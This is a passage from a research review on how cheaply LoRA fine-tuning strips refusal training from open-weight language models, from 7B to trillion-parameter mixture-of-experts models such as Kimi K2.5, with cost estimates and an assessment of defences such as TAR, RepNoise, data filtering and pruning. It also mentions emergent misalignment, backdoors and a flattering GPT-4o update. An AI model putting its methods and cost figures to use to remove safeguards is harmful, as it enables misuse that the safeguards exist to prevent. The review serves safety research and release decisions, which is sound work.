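The 405B run differs most from the others. To fit it on one machine with eight H100 GPUs, the team stored the frozen weights at 8 bits, used separate training software and then tested the adapter on another developer's 8-bit copy of the model. Precision probably mattered little, since even 4-bit storage did not hinder refusal removal at 7B. The additional matrices matter more because they triple the size of the adapter, bringing the share of parameters trained back to 0.61%, close to the 8B model's 0.68%. The 405B result therefore shows that rank 64 is enough when the adapter covers seven matrices per layer, but not whether it would have been enough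 with attention alone.

Qwen 2.5 avoids most of these problems. All five sizes come from one release, and the team adapted the same four matrices in each.

### More evidence from other models

Hossain and colleagues ran a similar comparison with newer software and a different search for settings. They fine-tuned two larger models with LoRA on 64 harmful examples, trying 30 combinations of settings for each. Llama 3 70B reached a compliance score of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version, and Qwen3 32B reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3 8B. They call these experiments preliminary. The 8B models had a larger search and more training examples, both of which should have favoured them, so the higher scores at 32B and 70B are fairly good evidence that larger size did not make refusal training harder to remove.

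A final score can still hide differences in how easily models change, since two models may end up at the same level after very different amounts of training. *Skin-Deep* (2026) helps here because it tracks compliance as the number of training examples grows. It used LoRA and harmless examples on three sizes of Qwen 2.5:

| Model | Before | 5 examples | 10 examples | 25 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
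| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.00 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All three models kept their refusals after 5 examples and lost nearly all of them by 10. The 14B model did not need noticeably more data than the 3B. However, the models differ in size by less than a factor of five, and a difference of two or three examples would not show up in these results.

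### Why a small correction may be enough

One explanation predates the work on refusals. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, asked how many adjustable numbers a model needs to learn a task. Instead of training all D parameters directly, they trained a short list of d numbers, z, and used a fixed random matrix P to spread its effect over the whole model:

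θ = θ₀ + Pz

Here θ₀ is the list of original parameters and θ the list of new ones. The intrinsic dimension of a task is roughly the smallest d that gives nearly the performance of full fine-tuning, usually 90% of it. For RoBERTa, an earlier language model, training 200 numbers was enough to reach that level on a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing.

They also found that larger models tend to have a lower intrinsic dimension after the same number of pre-training steps. If that holds for refusals, a 70B model needs a simpler correction than a 7B one, and a fixed rank leaves more room to spare as models grow. But they studied language-understanding tasks on much smaller models, and P spreads the change over all the weights, whereas LoRA confines it to low-rank corrections of particular matrices. Their finding makes the results above less surprising, but it can't be used to predict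 the rank needed.

A more specific explanation is that refusing depends on only a few directions inside the model. As a model reads a request, each layer produces a list of numbers called a hidden state, which has 4,096 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B. Earlier work found that harmful requests push the hidden state into a region spanned by a few directions, and that this leads the model to refuse. Building on this work, Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA on ten harmful examples and tracked the hidden states during training. Harmful requests activated those directions less and less, and the directions themselves shifted. As this happened, the attack success rate on AdvBench rose to 70.5%.

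If refusing involves only a few directions, rank 64 is plenty at any model width. Asif and Amiri's defence suggests that the changes they tracked are not just a side effect of the training. When they penalised changes along the refusal directions during training, the attack success rate stayed below 1%. Their defence trains a different kind of add-on from LoRA, so the comparison is not exact.

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) estimated the rank more directly in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. Any matrix is a sum of rank-1 pieces, up to 4,096 of them for most matrices in Llama 2-Chat 7B. They found that about 2.5% of the pieces, or fewer than 100, mattered for refusing but not for ordinary tasks. In one case, a change of rank 6 at most raised the attack success rate from zero to 71%, while average accuracy on six ordinary tests stayed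 at about 58%. Results for the 13B model were similar.

It is unclear whether the 2.5% holds for larger models. It would correspond to a rank of about 205 at the 70B model's width of 8,192 and about 410 at the 405B model's width of 16,384, both well above 64. Since rank 64 worked at 70B, either the number of directions does not grow in proportion to width or fine-tuning does not have to change all of them.

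Wei and colleagues have evidence for the second possibility. They froze the weights in the 7B model that mattered most for refusing and fine-tuned the rest. With 67% of the weights frozen, fine-tuning on 50 harmless examples still produced an attack success rate of 85%, compared with 91% when nothing was frozen. Fine-tuning seems able to create new routes around the original refusal mechanism, so the mechanism's compactness can't be the only reason small corrections work.

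### How much an adapter has to learn

In *LoRA Without Regret*, Thinking Machines trained adapters of rank 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models and compared them with full fine-tuning. High-rank adapters learned as quickly as full fine-tuning. Low-rank adapters kept up at first and then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks. Thinking Machines concludes that LoRA matches full fine-tuning as long as the adapter has enough capacity for the information in the training data.

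By a rough calculation, refusal removal is far from this limit. Earlier research suggests that a network can store up to about 2 bits per parameter, and memorising ordinary training text takes about 1 bit per token. If each of the 51 answers in Dombrowski and colleagues' training set has 200 tokens, memorising all of them would take about 10,000 bits. The rank-64 adapter for the 8B model could hold about 109 million bits, roughly 10,000 times as much, and even at rank 1 it could hold 1.7 million.

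The training text contains the same information whichever model learns it. At a fixed rank, however, an adapter's size increases with the width and depth of the model, so the adapter for the 70B model has nearly five times as many parameters as the one for the 8B model. By this reasoning, the adapter's absolute size matters, not the share of the model it trains.

The calculation is limited because two bits per parameter is a maximum reached after very long training, and an adapter with enough capacity may still learn slowly. But two other results from Thinking Machines make a shortage of rank even less likely in short runs. Early in training, adapters of different ranks improved at such similar rates that the researchers worried a bug was making the software ignore the rank. In reinforcement learning, where a model receives only a score for each answer, rank 1 matched full fine-tuning on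 mathematics problems.

Thinking Machines' other condition is that the adapter should cover the matrices in all layers, especially the feed-forward ones. Adapters on attention alone learned more slowly, even on small datasets. A rank-256 adapter on attention did worse than a rank-128 adapter on the feed-forward matrices, although both had about the same number of parameters. Dombrowski and colleagues adapted only attention in every model except the 405B, so the other models may have been limited in a way that a higher rank would not have fixed. This difference could be one reason the 405B model lost so little answer quality, although nobody has tested that.

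### LoRA and full fine-tuning on the same models

In 2023, Qi and colleagues found almost no difference between full fine-tuning and LoRA on Llama 2-Chat 7B when the examples were directly harmful. Hossain and colleagues extended the comparison to 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters. For each model and method, they tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the one with the highest compliance score among those where the model lost no more than 10% of its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The average compliance score was 0.82 for full fine-tuning and 0.81 for LoRA.

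The limit on lost accuracy has a large effect on such comparisons. Without it, the most compliant version of Qwen3 8B that full fine-tuning produced had fallen from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro, so it agreed to requests but was not much use for carrying them out.

*Token Buncher* (2025) found that LoRA removed fewer refusals than full fine-tuning at the same learning rate, though it preserved general ability better. Using the same rate puts LoRA at a disadvantage because LoRA works best with a much higher one. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) shows how much this can matter in a study of models that label prompts as safe or unsafe. Its first comparison of the two methods was inconclusive, but when the researchers chose a learning rate for each method separately, LoRA averaged 84.5% and full fine-tuning 84.1% over 15 runs each. The learning rate cannot fully explain the *Token Buncher*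 result, because raising it for LoRA removed more refusals but also sharply reduced the model's general ability.

In other experiments, LoRA weakened refusals more than full fine-tuning did. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024) studied chat models fine-tuned to understand images, using data that happened to include some harmful text. The 7B model answered 10.6% of AdvBench requests after LoRA and 6.5% after full fine-tuning. At 13B, the rates were 4.4% and 2.1%. When Zong and colleagues removed the harmful text they had found and trained again, the two methods produced similar rates. They suspect that LoRA picks up a small amount of harmful data more readily than full fine-tuning does.

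Low-rank adaptation can also add refusals to a model. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) did this with reasoning models of three sizes, making them about as safe as full fine-tuning did while preserving more of their reasoning ability. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), a rank-128 adapter came within about 0.6 percentage points of full fine-tuning on Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. These results make it less surprising that a low-rank adapter can remove refusal training.

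LoRA and full fine-tuning can produce different models even when their scores are similar. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) compared the weight matrices that each method produces and found that their structures differ markedly. Two models altered by different methods could therefore refuse equally rarely on a test but behave differently elsewhere.

### Cases where rank and size interact

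The strongest reason to doubt that the same rank suffices at every size comes from research on a different behaviour, emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) tested three sizes of Qwen 2.5 trained at a range of ranks. At 7B and 14B, the rate of such answers stayed at or below about 2% at every rank. At 32B, the rate was highest at rank 1 and fell as the rank increased.

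So the effect of rank can change abruptly with model size, and a result from 14B would have been a poor guide to 32B. Unexpectedly, the smallest adapter had the largest effect, which gives no support to the worry that large models need a higher rank.

Rank can also have opposite effects on different behaviours. *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025) trained adapters of rank 4 to 512 on tampered data. Higher-rank adapters were less affected by tampering meant to reduce general accuracy, but were more likely to learn a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers.

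We still lack a refusal experiment that varies rank and model size together. Hossain and colleagues searched over ranks 8, 16, 32 and 64 but published only the best result for each model, and Dombrowski and colleagues used a single rank. Rank 64 was high enough at 70B and 72B, but these results do not show how much lower the rank could have been, or whether the minimum rank rises or falls as models grow.

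## Mixtral and Kimi K2.5: when only part of the model is active

For dense models such as the Llama and Qwen models above, memory and training time both grow in proportion to size. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so its memory use depends on its total parameters, while its computing time depends on the number active per token. Many of the largest open-weight models now work this way, including Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter model that Beijing-based Moonshot AI released in January 2026.

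### How a token reaches its experts

A mixture-of-experts model replaces a layer's feed-forward block with several blocks, called experts, and adds a small router that sends each token to a few of them.

Mixtral 8x7B, from the French company Mistral AI, has eight experts in each layer and uses two per token. Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, give the output for a token x as

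y = G₁(x)E₁(x) + G₂(x)E₂(x) + … + G₈(x)E₈(x)

Here Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and Gᵢ(x) is its weight in the sum. The router scores all eight experts, keeps the two highest scores and turns them into weights that add up to 1. The other six weights are zero, so the software does not run those experts. All eight still have to stay in memory, because the router may pick any of them for the next token.

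Mixtral 8x7B has 47 billion parameters rather than 8 × 7 = 56 billion, because its experts share the rest of the network. Each expert consists of three matrices of 4,096 by 14,336, or 176 million parameters. Eight experts in each of 32 layers come to 45.1 billion, and the shared parts add about 1.6 billion. A token passes through only two experts per layer, which is 11.3 billion parameters, so with the shared parts, 13 billion parameters are active.

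Kimi K2.5 uses a much smaller share of its parameters for each token than Mixtral does. NVIDIA's specifications page, *Kimi-K2.5* (2026), lists 384 experts in each layer, of which eight are selected per token, plus one that every token uses. The model has 1 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. By the same arithmetic as for Mixtral, the 384 selectable experts hold about 98% of the parameters, and each token uses 2% of those experts.

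Developers build models this way because extra experts improve a model without adding much computation per token. *Kimi K2* (2025), the Kimi Team's technical report on the model that K2.5 extends, describes small-scale tests in which models with more experts in total predicted text better, with the number of active experts fixed at eight. A model with eight times as many experts as it used per token needed 1.69 times as much training compute to reach the same accuracy as one with 48 times as many. Kimi K2 has 54% more parameters than DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model with a similar design, but 12% fewer active parameters.

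### Fourteen times the memory, half the computation

The table applies the earlier rules for dense models, except that the number of operations depends only on the active parameters. Processing a token takes two operations per active parameter, and training a LoRA adapter on it takes about four. Memory still depends on all the parameters, at half a byte each for 4-bit storage.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | 4-bit weights | Operations to read a token | Operations to train on a token |
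|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 70 billion | 35 GB | 140 billion | 280 billion |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 47 billion | 13 billion | 24 GB | 26 billion | 52 billion |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 500 GB | 64 billion | 128 billion |

Kimi K2.5 needs 14 times as much memory as Llama 3 70B but only 46% as much computation per token. Training the 70B model on the 1.5 million tokens in the earlier example took about 57 minutes of GPU time. By the same formula, Kimi K2.5 would take about 26 minutes, and a dense model with a trillion parameters would take more than 13 hours.

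The 26 minutes is a lower limit, because mixture-of-experts models use GPUs less efficiently than dense models. If the software processes 1,000 tokens at once, each layer of Kimi K2.5 sends every token to 8 of its 384 experts, so an average expert receives about 21 tokens. The GPU has to fetch the weights of nearly every expert but does little work with each one. In a dense layer, it fetches the weights once and applies them to all 1,000 tokens. Jiang and colleagues mention that the active parameter count leaves out this extra memory traffic and the work of routing.

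Thinking Machines' *Model Lineup*, the documentation for a commercial fine-tuning service, describes the cost of mixture-of-experts models as proportional to their active parameters and recommends them over dense models for that reason. It lists both Kimi K2.5 and Llama 3.3 70B.

Memory is a more serious obstacle for anyone working alone. Moonshot publishes Kimi K2.5 in 4-bit form, with one quantization constant for every 32 weights. If each constant takes 16 bits, the constants add about 62 GB. The weights then need eight 80 GB cards, while a 70B model fits on one. Eight A100s rent for between $9 and $40 an hour in Thunder Compute's price comparison, but the real price is probably higher because NVIDIA lists only the newer H100 and H200 as supported hardware. Nobody can run this on a home computer with one graphics card, but renting an eight-card machine for an afternoon costs far less than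 buying a GPU.

Newer models may not keep computation this low. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, that model has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active. It therefore needs about 1,400 GB at 4 bits and about 50% more computation per token than a dense 70B model. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July 2026 (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). In October the company announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a successor in the same size class. It plans to publish those weights too, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

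### The Mixtral run of Lermen and colleagues

Mistral released Mixtral in December 2023, two months after the first version of the paper on Llama 2-Chat 70B. Lermen and colleagues added an experiment on the chat version of Mixtral in an appendix to a later version of the paper. They trained the adapter on 4-bit weights instead of the 8-bit weights they had used for the Llama models.

They report that the method also worked on Mixtral, and they plot refusals in each RefusalBench category falling during training on an A100. They give no final refusal rate in the text. They also searched for refusals with a different list of phrases, about twice as long as the one for Llama, so small differences between the two models' refusal rates would be hard to interpret.

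General ability fell slightly:

| Test | Mixtral before | Mixtral after | Llama 2-Chat 70B before | Llama 2-Chat 70B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.683 | 0.676 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| HellaSwag | 0.859 | 0.853 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

Mixtral lost 0.7 points on each test. Rounding could explain part of the loss if the original Mixtral was tested at a higher precision, which the appendix does not specify. The altered Mixtral still scored higher than the altered Llama on both tests, with less than a fifth as many active parameters.

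The two models also learned to refuse in different ways. Mistral trained Mixtral's chat version on instructions and then on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Jiang and colleagues describe no equivalent of Meta's separate safety reward model and large safety datasets. If Mixtral lost its refusals more easily, weaker refusal training could be the reason.

### Eight models from 7 to 141 billion parameters

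Kim, Song and colleagues (2025) provide much better measurements in *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*. To test a defence they were developing, they first measured how much ordinary LoRA training weakened eight mixture-of-experts chat models. They asked each model a standard set of harmful questions and used a classifier, Llama Guard 4, to count the unsafe answers.

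They trained the five larger models on 500 harmful examples. For the two largest, Llama 4 Scout and Mixtral 8x22B, they stored the frozen weights at 4 bits. The table gives the share of unsafe answers and the score on a shortened, corrected version of MMLU, both as percentages.

| Model | Total (active) parameters | Unsafe before | Unsafe after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
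| gpt-oss-20b | 21B (3.6B) | 2 | 84 | 85.4 | 77.5 |
| Qwen3 30B | 30B (3.3B) | 1 | 67 | 89.6 | 89.1 |
| Phi 3.5 MoE | 42B (6.6B) | 2 | 83 | 83.3 | 80.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout, 4-bit | 109B (17B) | 7 | 79 | 90.4 | 89.5 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, 4-bit | 141B (39B) | 7 | 78 | 78.9 | 66.5 |

The share of unsafe answers after training shows no trend with either total or active parameters. The question set has 100 items, so each figure is uncertain by about 8 points either way, and only Qwen3's score is clearly below the two highest.

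The last two rows add evidence about quantization in larger models. The earlier comparison of refusals at 4 and 8 bits only covered models up to 7B. These two models are more than 15 times that size, and adapters trained on 4-bit weights removed most of their refusals, leaving refusal rates in the same range as those of the smaller models. Kim and colleagues did not repeat the two runs at 16 bits, so rounding may still have a small effect, but these results make a large one unlikely.

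Loss of general ability varied much more. Mixtral 8x22B fell by 12.4 points on MMLU and gpt-oss-20b by 7.9, while Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3 lost less than a point. Rounding did not cause Mixtral 8x22B's drop, because another copy trained at 4 bits, with the defence switched on, scored 78.4. The smaller Mixtral that Lermen and colleagues altered lost less than a point, so a severe loss is not typical of the architecture or even of the Mixtral family.

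The three smallest models, with 7 to 16 billion parameters, were trained more mildly, with the 500 harmful examples making up at most a tenth of the training data. Their share of unsafe answers rose from 0–3% to 37–72%. Because the training differed, comparing these figures with those in the table does not show the effect of model size.

### How fine-tuning moves the router

Refusals in a mixture-of-experts model depend partly on where the router sends a token. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which harmful requests consistently activated certain experts, and models became much less safe without those experts. They then tracked the router while fine-tuning the three smallest models. It gradually sent harmful requests to a different mix of experts, and the models gave more unsafe answers as the routing shifted further. Training on harmless examples alone had the same effect to a lesser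 degree.

That is only a correlation, but their defence, which penalises any change in how the router handles harmful requests, partly tests whether the link is causal. With the penalty, the five larger models gave unsafe answers to 2% to 8% of the questions after the same training, instead of 67% to 84%. Preserving the routing therefore preserved most of the refusals. Someone who wants to remove the refusals would leave the penalty out.

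This mechanism might make mixture-of-experts models easier to alter with a small update. The router selects experts based on the token's hidden state, so a slight change to that state in an early layer can send the token to different experts later on, each with its own several million weights, whereas a dense model uses the same weights for every token. However, nobody seems to have compared the two kinds of model with the same training data and refusal training, and the scores above (67% to 84%) are no higher than those of dense models in other studies.

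### Kimi K2.5: refusal removal at a trillion parameters

In April 2026, Yong and colleagues published a safety evaluation of Kimi K2.5. According to secondary accounts, fine-tuning with less than $500 of compute and about ten hours of work reduced the model's refusal rate on HarmBench from 100% to 5%.

The price is plausible. At the A100 rates above, ten hours on an eight-card machine costs between $87 and $402.

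The $500 budget suggests that the Kimi K2.5 update was low-rank, but does not prove it. Full fine-tuning would take about 12 TB of memory, or more than 150 cards with 80 GB each, and $500 would rent that many for only about three hours at the cheapest A100 price. The three figures also do not show how the update affected the model's general ability, which matters because Mixtral 8x22B lost 12 points.

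The 5% refusal rate is higher than the 1% that Lermen and colleagues measured at 70B, but they used different requests and counted refusals differently. The model also did not necessarily fulfill the other 95% of requests. If the secondary accounts are right, Kimi K2.5, which is 14 times the size of Llama 2-Chat 70B, lost nearly all its refusals at a cost of the same order of magnitude. This result is weak evidence about a dense model of that size, which would need over 30 times as much computation per token as Kimi K2.5.

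### Whether a low rank is still enough

Kimi K2.5 is an exception to the rule that an adapter of fixed rank trains a smaller share of a larger model, because its experts are narrow. It has more than 23,000 experts, with matrices of 7,168 by 2,048. A rank-64 adapter on every expert would train 4.0% of the experts' weights, compared with 1.6% for an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix.

Even at rank 1, an adapter that covers the experts would have 637 million parameters, more than twice as many as the rank-64 adapters that Dombrowski and colleagues trained for 70B models. At rank 64 it would have 41 billion, which at 12 bytes each would take up almost as much memory as the 4-bit model. The model's total size therefore affects the memory needed for the adapter as well as for the frozen weights, unless the adapter leaves out the experts.

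The best evidence on rank comes from ordinary tasks. In *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained three models of 20 to 30 billion parameters on mathematics and on sorting requests by intent. With LoRA on the experts' own matrices, average accuracy was 68.5% at rank 1 and 69.1% at rank 2, but rank 1 did less damage to general ability.

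They attribute this to the nonlinear step between an expert's matrices, which lets a rank-1 change to an early matrix push the expert's output in many directions, and to each token combining the changes from several experts. In Qwen3 30B, the combined effect of the rank-1 changes in a layer was spread over the equivalent of 64 directions for one task and 69 for the other, so rank 1 restricts such a model much less than it seems to.

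The adapter's placement mattered more than its rank. An adapter on attention alone averaged 61.7%, while one of similar size on the expert blocks averaged 68.6%. Thinking Machines also found in its own tests that adapting feed-forward matrices worked better. One drawback of adapting the experts, which Li and colleagues also point out, is that each expert learns only from the tokens it receives. With a small training set of 10,000 tokens, an average expert in Kimi K2.5 gets about 200, and some may get none.

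A July 2026 study of 24 open models provides the main reason to expect difficulty at a trillion parameters. It found that refusal is spread widely across a model's layers, especially in trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts models, so changing only a few layers might leave much of the refusal behaviour in place.

But a low-rank adapter can still correct matrices in every layer at once. In Kimi K2.5, even rank 1 would allow a separate correction in each of 61 layers. The finding is therefore a reason to cover all the layers, but much weaker evidence about the rank needed in each. Wei and colleagues' experiment with frozen weights also suggests that fine-tuning may not have to undo the original mechanism everywhere.

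The July study found that the type of safety training and the architecture most reliably predicted how a model responded to having its refusals weakened. It did not train adapters, so the question remains open for LoRA. Kimi K2.5 differs from Llama 2-Chat 70B in both safety training and architecture, and either could explain a difference in how easily the two models lose their refusals, regardless of parameter count.

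## How developers have responded: resistant training and tests before release

Lermen and colleagues drew a lesson for developers from their 2023 experiment: anyone assessing the risks of publishing a model's weights should include what people could do by fine-tuning them. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Once the weights are public, anyone can change them.
2. Removing the refusals is cheap.
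3. The changed model keeps its abilities.
4. Refusal training therefore does not prevent misuse of an open-weight model.

Some researchers have since tried to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning. OpenAI instead fine-tuned its own open-weight model before release to see how dangerous it could become.

### From cheap removal to release decisions

By 2024, the GPU time for altering a 70B model cost under $3, and most altered models scored nearly as well on standard tests as they had before. Few people dispute these facts, but people disagree about how much they matter.

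Removing refusals takes skill and data, which a low GPU price leaves out. These requirements do little to limit who can use an altered model, though, because one person can supply them and others can download the result. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. The cost of running the largest models is a more lasting obstacle.

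Another objection is that a model without refusals may add little to what people can find elsewhere. Mazeika's team, for example, could answer half of a sample of AdvBench requests with a short web search, so an answered request is not necessarily a new danger. The objection is weaker for more capable models, which can answer questions that a quick search cannot. Developers have to measure how much a particular model adds, because a refusal count does not show this.

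Refusals also protect people who don't modify the weights. If a company runs an unmodified Llama model as a help desk, the assistant still declines to write scam emails. The conclusion should therefore be only that refusal training does not stop someone who sets out to remove it. But ordinary users can also lose some of its protection by accident, because fine-tuning on harmless examples weakens refusals too.

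Publishing the weights may be worthwhile even if some people misuse them. Casper and colleagues point out that DeepSeek R1 allowed independent safety research on a model close to the frontier, and that keeping some models closed could hinder science or concentrate power. But mistakes in published weights are hard to correct. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a closed model, after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which was downloaded more than 3 million times a month.

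Despite these objections, refusal training is still not a barrier to deliberate misuse. But the objections do show that the decision to publish a model depends on what it can do without its refusals, how much of that is new, and what the public gains from having the weights, as well as how cheaply the refusals can be removed.

### Training a model against simulated attacks

Tamper-resistant training is meant to keep safeguards in place when someone later fine-tunes the model. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced one of the best-known methods, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR).

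TAR starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. In each round, the software simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model to remove that safeguard, then measures how much of it is left. It uses the result to adjust the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. A second measurement discourages changes that would harm the model's ordinary abilities. Over many rounds, training tries to minimise

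λ₁ × L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × L_retain(θ)

θ stands for the model's weights and attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack. L_TR is low when the safeguard still works after the attack, and L_retain is low when the model still performs well on harmless text. The two λ values set how much each term counts.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on Llama 3 8B. In their main experiments, the safeguard suppressed knowledge related to weapons, which they measured with the multiple-choice WMDP questions. The aim is a low score, and guessing gives 25%. They then attacked the model with up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning, most lasting 500 steps, and averaged the scores after all of these attacks.

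| Subject | No safeguard | TAR, before attack | TAR, after attack | Best other method, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 61.3% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 44.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 41.3% |

TAR kept most of the knowledge suppressed on average, while the other methods lost most of their effect. But it also lowered accuracy on unrelated exam questions by an average of 10.6 percentage points, which would affect every user of the model.

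TAR did much less to protect refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, the average attack success rate on HarmBench was 72.5% for the ordinary Llama 3 8B and 63.9% for the version with TAR. Even before any attack, TAR lowered the model's score on the MT-Bench conversation test from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

RepNoise, another method from 2024, trains the model so that its hidden states for harmful text move towards random noise, leaving less information for later fine-tuning to recover (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, *Antibody*, 2026). In Tamirisa and colleagues' comparison, a Llama 2 7B model with RepNoise had an attack success rate of 74.5% after fine-tuning. This gives little sign of lasting protection, though the result is not directly comparable with TAR's because the two methods were applied to different starting models.

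### How durable the protection is

Developers usually choose the attacks they test their own defences on, so independent tests are especially informative. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) examined several such defences in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and cautioned against relying too heavily on them in their current state. They found that durability is hard to measure and that a flawed evaluation can easily make a safeguard look stronger than it is.

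Casper and colleagues reached a similar judgement in their 2026 review. Papers that introduce defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. In tests by other researchers, however, even the best defences lasted only several hundred steps of fine-tuning. Those that lasted longer tended to reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency considerably.

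The number of steps matters because it determines what an attack costs:

cost of attack = cost per step × number of steps

Training time and the cost per step both grow roughly in proportion to the size of a dense model. How the number of steps needed changes with size is unknown. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, treats this as a central question for open-weight safeguards, and its author knew of no rigorous study of it.

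The essay estimates that fine-tuning a model of about 7 billion parameters for 10,000 steps costs around $200. If a 70B model's safeguards also lasted 10,000 steps, the attack would cost about $2,000, which might deter a casual user but not a well-funded group. The increase would be smaller if the safeguards failed in fewer steps on larger models, as one might expect if larger models learn more from each example.

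### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Refusal training hides knowledge that the model already has, while filtering the training data is meant to stop the model from acquiring it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering by removing material related to biological threats from the training text and then training 6.9-billion-parameter models on it from scratch.

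The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the missing subject, far more than the several hundred that other defences withstood in independent tests. Restoring the knowledge requires training the model on it, which takes much more text than getting a model to use knowledge it already contains. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, though it also discarded many harmless documents.

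Filtering limits only what the model itself knows, not information that a user or a search tool supplies. Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that it can durably limit knowledge of a whole scientific field, but not a general tendency such as toxicity or a willingness to answer harmful requests. A filtered model can therefore lose its refusals as easily as any other. It would then agree to help with the missing subject but know little about it, and it would write scam emails as well as ever.

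Filtering is also hard to apply to skills with both harmful and harmless uses. Finding a flaw in a program, for example, helps a defender as much as an attacker, so removing all the relevant text would make the model less useful to both.

### The pruning study: 8B, 14B and 32B

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) offer a rare comparison of one defence across model sizes in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. They looked for the weights that a model relies on when it writes harmful answers, then pruned them (set them to zero), except for those that also mattered for ordinary tasks. They needed to prune only about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

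They tested whether the protection would survive ordinary use by fine-tuning pruned and unpruned models on harmless instructions with LoRA and then giving them harmful requests. The table shows the average StrongREJECT score, where 0 is a refusal or a useless answer and 1 is full compliance. The last column gives the reduction under a different attack, which uses a very long prompt and does not change the weights.

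| Model | Unpruned, after fine-tuning | Pruned, after fine-tuning | Reduction | Reduction, long-prompt attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.300 | 0.036 | 88.0% | 43.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.204 | 0.083 | 59.4% | 92.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.224 | 0.153 | 31.8% | 94.7% |

After harmless fine-tuning, the benefit of pruning falls steeply as model size increases from 8B to 32B parameters. There are several reasons not to extrapolate this trend to 70B, where it would imply almost no benefit.

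The 8B model is a Llama model and the other two are Qwen models, so the drop from 88% to 59% could reflect differences between the families. The long-prompt results also suggest this, because the Llama model benefits least and the two Qwen models benefit about equally. Only the 14B and 32B models can be compared by size within a family. Each was run three times, and the pruned scores varied between runs by about 0.03 to 0.04, so the gap of 0.07 is suggestive but could be partly due to chance.

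Orgad and colleagues also tuned the pruning separately for each model. Before excluding the weights needed for ordinary tasks, they selected the top 0.004% of weights in the 8B model, 0.001% in the 14B model and 0.0007% in the 32B model. The larger models may have kept less protection because they were pruned less.

A separate test by Orgad and colleagues suggests that larger size could even help. They pruned varying amounts from Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5B to 32B parameters, and could reduce harmful answers in the larger models with less damage to ordinary abilities. But they did not fine-tune the pruned models afterwards, so larger models may still relearn harmful answers more easily.

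The pruned Llama model refused 70.1% of ordinary questions about personal finance, up from 2.3% before pruning. The pruned Qwen models still answered nearly all of them, though they often apologized first.

The pruned models held up well against most attack prompts, but deliberately fine-tuning them on a small set of harmful examples largely restored their harmful answers, although some of those answers looked useful but lacked substance. Orgad and colleagues present the work as insight into how models function, not as a defence ready for use. Pruning would most plausibly help people who fine-tune a model for an innocent purpose and want to keep its safeguards.

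### Defences above 70 billion parameters

The tests of TAR, RepNoise, *Deep Ignorance* and pruning all used models of 32 billion parameters or fewer, smaller than the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat model that Lermen and colleagues altered in 2023. Expense may be part of the reason, since TAR runs simulated attacks throughout training, and filtering training data requires training a model from scratch.

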